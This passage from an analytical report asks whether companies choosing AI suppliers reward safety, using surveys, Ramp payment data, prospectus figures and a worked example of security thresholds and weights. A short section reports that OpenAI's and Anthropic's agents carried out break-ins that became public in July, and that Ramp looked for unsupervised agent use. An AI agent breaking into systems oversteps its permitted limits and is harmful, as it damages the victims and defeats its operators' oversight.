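| Where do you keep our data? | Hardly, but the question excludes DeepSeek's own service, which stores data in China |
| How long do you keep our data? | Yes. The answer can even differ between two models from one developer |
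| Have you had a serious incident? | Yes, if the developer knows about it and admits it |
| Have outsiders tested your models for dangerous abilities, and what did they find? | Yes, but general security questionnaires don't ask this |

An *indemnity*, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs, depends more on how much money a developer has than on how careful it is. It is also worth little in a catastrophe. Anthropic warned in October, in its prospectus for selling shares to the public, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

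How long a developer keeps data can affect sales. Anthropic angered some customers in 2026 when it told them it had to store data from users of Fable 5, its expensive top model, for 30 days. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, reports that Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, blamed the model's disappointing uptake on its price and on storage rules imposed by regulators. Stored conversations help a developer investigate misuse, but they can also be stolen. A buyer worried about leaks could therefore mark Anthropic down for a rule that someone worried about cyberattacks would welcome. Kharazian named price and storage together, so his remark doesn't show how many customers the rule alone put off.

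### Thresholds and weights

A buyer can use a criterion as a *threshold*, which rejects every supplier below a certain level, or as a *weight*, which gives a supplier more credit the better it does. Suppose that five invented suppliers charge the same price and have these scores out of 100:

| Supplier | Security | Capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 95 | 78 | 173 |
| Hazel | 80 | 90 | 170 |
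| Larch | 72 | 85 | 157 |
| Maple | 55 | 95 | 150 |
| Oak | 40 | 75 | 115 |

A company that ignores security picks Maple, the most capable. A company that requires a security score of at least 70 and then chooses on capability alone picks Hazel. One that gives security and capability equal weight picks Fir. The last two companies could truthfully tell Menlo that security was a reason for their choice.

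If every company uses the threshold, Maple loses all its customers because of its security score. But security scores don't predict which of Fir, Hazel and Larch the companies choose. They all choose Hazel, and would still do so if Fir's security score rose to 100 or fell to 71. An analyst with sales figures for only these three would wrongly conclude that buyers don't care about security.

The two rules also reward developers differently. Under a threshold, Maple could win every customer by raising its security score from 55 to 70, while Fir would gain nothing from further improvement. Thresholds encourage careless developers to reach the minimum but give careful ones no commercial reason to exceed it.

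Buyers probably use standard security questions mainly as a minimum requirement, since the leading developers give much the same answers. The limited use of Chinese models in America is consistent with this. In the 2025 a16z survey, 23 per cent of large companies used OpenAI's o3 model in production and 3 per cent used DeepSeek. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 only 5.8 per cent of businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering open and Chinese models. These models are often cheaper, so something other than price must be putting companies off. It could be distrust of Chinese developers, weaker performance or habit. More than 96 per cent of the businesses on these platforms also used OpenAI or Anthropic, so most had added a cheap model for some tasks rather than replaced their main supplier.

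Familiar suppliers have an advantage when buyers set minimum requirements, because they have already met them. In the January 2026 survey, 65 per cent of companies said they preferred products from established suppliers when available, citing trust, compatibility with existing systems and simpler purchasing. This preference helps Microsoft, whose Copilot products many companies use, regardless of the safety record of the developer that made the underlying model.

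### Surveys and payment records

Wang and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the companies in the January 2026 survey used OpenAI's models in production and 44 per cent used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56 per cent of their spending on models. These figures come from 100 senior executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The executives were not a random sample, and even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 10 points on Anthropic's 44 per cent.

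The spending figures also come from survey answers rather than company accounts. An executive may not know what every department pays, especially as 81 per cent of the companies used models from at least three families. Executives' forecasts need even more caution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, they expected 53 per cent of their 2026 spending to go to OpenAI and 18 per cent each to Anthropic and Google.

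Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 70,000 American businesses, has records of actual payments. Each month it publishes the share of these businesses that pay each AI developer. In January 2026, 35.9 per cent paid OpenAI and 19.5 per cent paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). Both sources thus gave OpenAI about 1.8 times as many customers as Anthropic, although their percentages were very different. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic led by 44.8 to 40.6 per cent.

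Payment records also have gaps. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) notes that Ramp's main measure counts the companies that pay a developer, not how much they pay. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, and many of the largest companies use other payment systems. Google's adoption is hard to measure from this data because Google includes Gemini in office software that businesses already buy.

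Everyone who publishes these rankings has some connection to the developers. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, and a16z has one in OpenAI. At least ten investors have backed both Ramp and Anthropic, according to *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), a post on Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes financial commentary. Ramp still reported OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic in January, so its investors' interests don't seem to have determined the order.

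The ranking by number of paying businesses is close to the experts' ranking, and closer than any opinion poll examined earlier. In October, 6.3 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid xAI, which Kharazian calls SpaceXAI. Google had 4.5 per cent in January, and Mistral had less than 1 per cent in September. If Google's share has barely changed since January, businesses rank the five developers in the same order as the AI Safety Index, except that xAI and Google swap places. That gives a Kendall's tau of 0.8, and a random ordering would match or exceed that about 4 per cent of the time.

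But safety grades can't explain how businesses arrived at this order, or why consumers shifted in the spring. In December 2025 Anthropic already had the highest grade, but fewer than half as many customers on Ramp as OpenAI. It has since overtaken OpenAI. Kharazian's figures suggest that programming is the reason, because engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. In the a16z survey, executives who used Anthropic for software development and data analysis said that rapid gains in capability had persuaded them.

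Kharazian finds that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn on Ramp. The median business spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI, or just under $10,000 a year for a business with 50 employees. A thorough review of several developers could cost such a business as much as the product, so relying on a well-known name may be the sensible choice.

The biggest customers can afford a review and also bargain. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian writes that businesses have more bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the developers offer them discounts. Nothing in his account suggests that customers used this power to demand outside testing or better protection of model weights, but he was answering a question about spending commitments and may have had no reason to mention other terms.

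### After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The government's expulsion of Anthropic on 27 February gave companies a reason to drop the developer, particularly if they hoped to win defence work. It also gave those that admired Anthropic's refusal a reason to become customers. Ramp published these shares of businesses paying each developer:

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
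| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |

Anthropic gained a record 6.3 points in March, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). The previous record was 4.9 points in February, and nearly all of that gain came before the expulsion. If Anthropic would have gained another 4.9 points in March without the dispute, then the dispute added at most about 1.4 points. Even those could reflect the publicity, or growth that was already speeding up.

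Some companies may have left OpenAI over its own Pentagon deal. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that OpenAI's share barely moved in March but fell by 2.9 points in April. A month's delay is plausible because companies take longer than app users to cancel a contract. The loss didn't last. Ramp then changed how it tracks suppliers, so its later figures are not comparable with those in the table, but it also recalculated the earlier ones. On the new basis, OpenAI's share was 40.6 per cent in both October 2025 and October 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

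Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of businesses that paid Anthropic or OpenAI paid both. Given April's shares, about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. A company that pays both could move most of its work from one to the other without changing Ramp's count.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that the dispute may lead customers to delay buying, decide not to buy or ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that customers left. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which limits the direct loss. Ramp's data can't show whether defence contractors dropped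 Claude, because new customers would mask a few hundred departures.

In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions. Some buyers count dependable supply as part of safety, yet the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points that month.

### After the summer's break-ins

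The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents became public in July. Ramp's figures, on the new basis, show no exodus from either developer.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

OpenAI, whose agents carried out the larger attack, grew faster than Anthropic in September. Kharazian had credited OpenAI's earlier recovery to GPT-5.6 Sol, which he said programmers increasingly preferred.

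Businesses' spending on tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge for use, jumped 42 per cent in July but then stalled, growing only 1.5 per cent in August and September together, Freedom Bunker reports. Spending on Anthropic's tokens fell by 13 per cent in September. Companies were still using more tokens, which counts against fear of uncontrolled agents as the explanation. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens had fallen 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March to $0.68. At that price, a company has to use 69 per cent more tokens to spend the same amount as in March. Some businesses had also made cheaper models the default for their staff.

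Companies that stayed with a developer may still have cared about safety. Like individual users, they had no obviously safer developer to move to, and Ramp's data would miss many of those that switched to Gemini. Switching can also be expensive. The 2025 a16z survey found that companies had become reluctant to replace a model once they had written pages of instructions for it and tested the results. Ramp describes the cost of switching as low, perhaps because many of its customers are smaller and use simpler tools.

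A worried company might also keep its supplier and supervise the product more closely. Ramp's economists looked for signs of agents working unsupervised by measuring businesses' AI use on Sundays, when few employees are at work to start a task. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Most use therefore seems to take place with an employee supervising. But the fall doesn't show that companies had become more cautious, because it would also happen if office workers started using AI more during the week.

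xAI, which had an F in the AI Safety Index, grew fastest that autumn. The share of businesses paying xAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, twice Anthropic's gain, while OpenAI's share stayed level. Kharazian attributes the growth to xAI's programming tools and a popular agent. If many companies required at least a D on the index, xAI should have struggled to win their business.

### What revenue can show

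Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its number of customers. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It also reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900 per cent, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 in one year spent about $900 in the next, counting those who cut back or left.

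Revenue grew 14-fold. If the same retention rate applied to the first half of the year, customers from the year before would account for about nine-fourteenths of revenue, or 64 per cent. Most of the growth would then come from companies that had chosen Anthropic before it refused the Pentagon and had probably found more work for Claude. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. The loyalty of these earlier customers is therefore some evidence of what they value, but it is at least as likely to reflect satisfaction with the product as approval of the company's conduct.

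New customers are better evidence of how companies choose. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that Anthropic wins about 70 per cent of first-time buyers who choose between it and OpenAI. Ramp attributes this to engineers and other early enthusiasts who recommended Claude to their colleagues. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have made some of those recommendations easier to accept, but total revenue can't isolate that effect, especially when five customers provide about a quarter of it.

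Purchasing departments' records would be more useful than asking executives to remember why they chose a developer. A company that scores several developers on security, price and performance before signing a contract has written down both its criteria and its choice. Researchers could compare the two across a few hundred purchases to see how often a better security score changed which developer won the contract.
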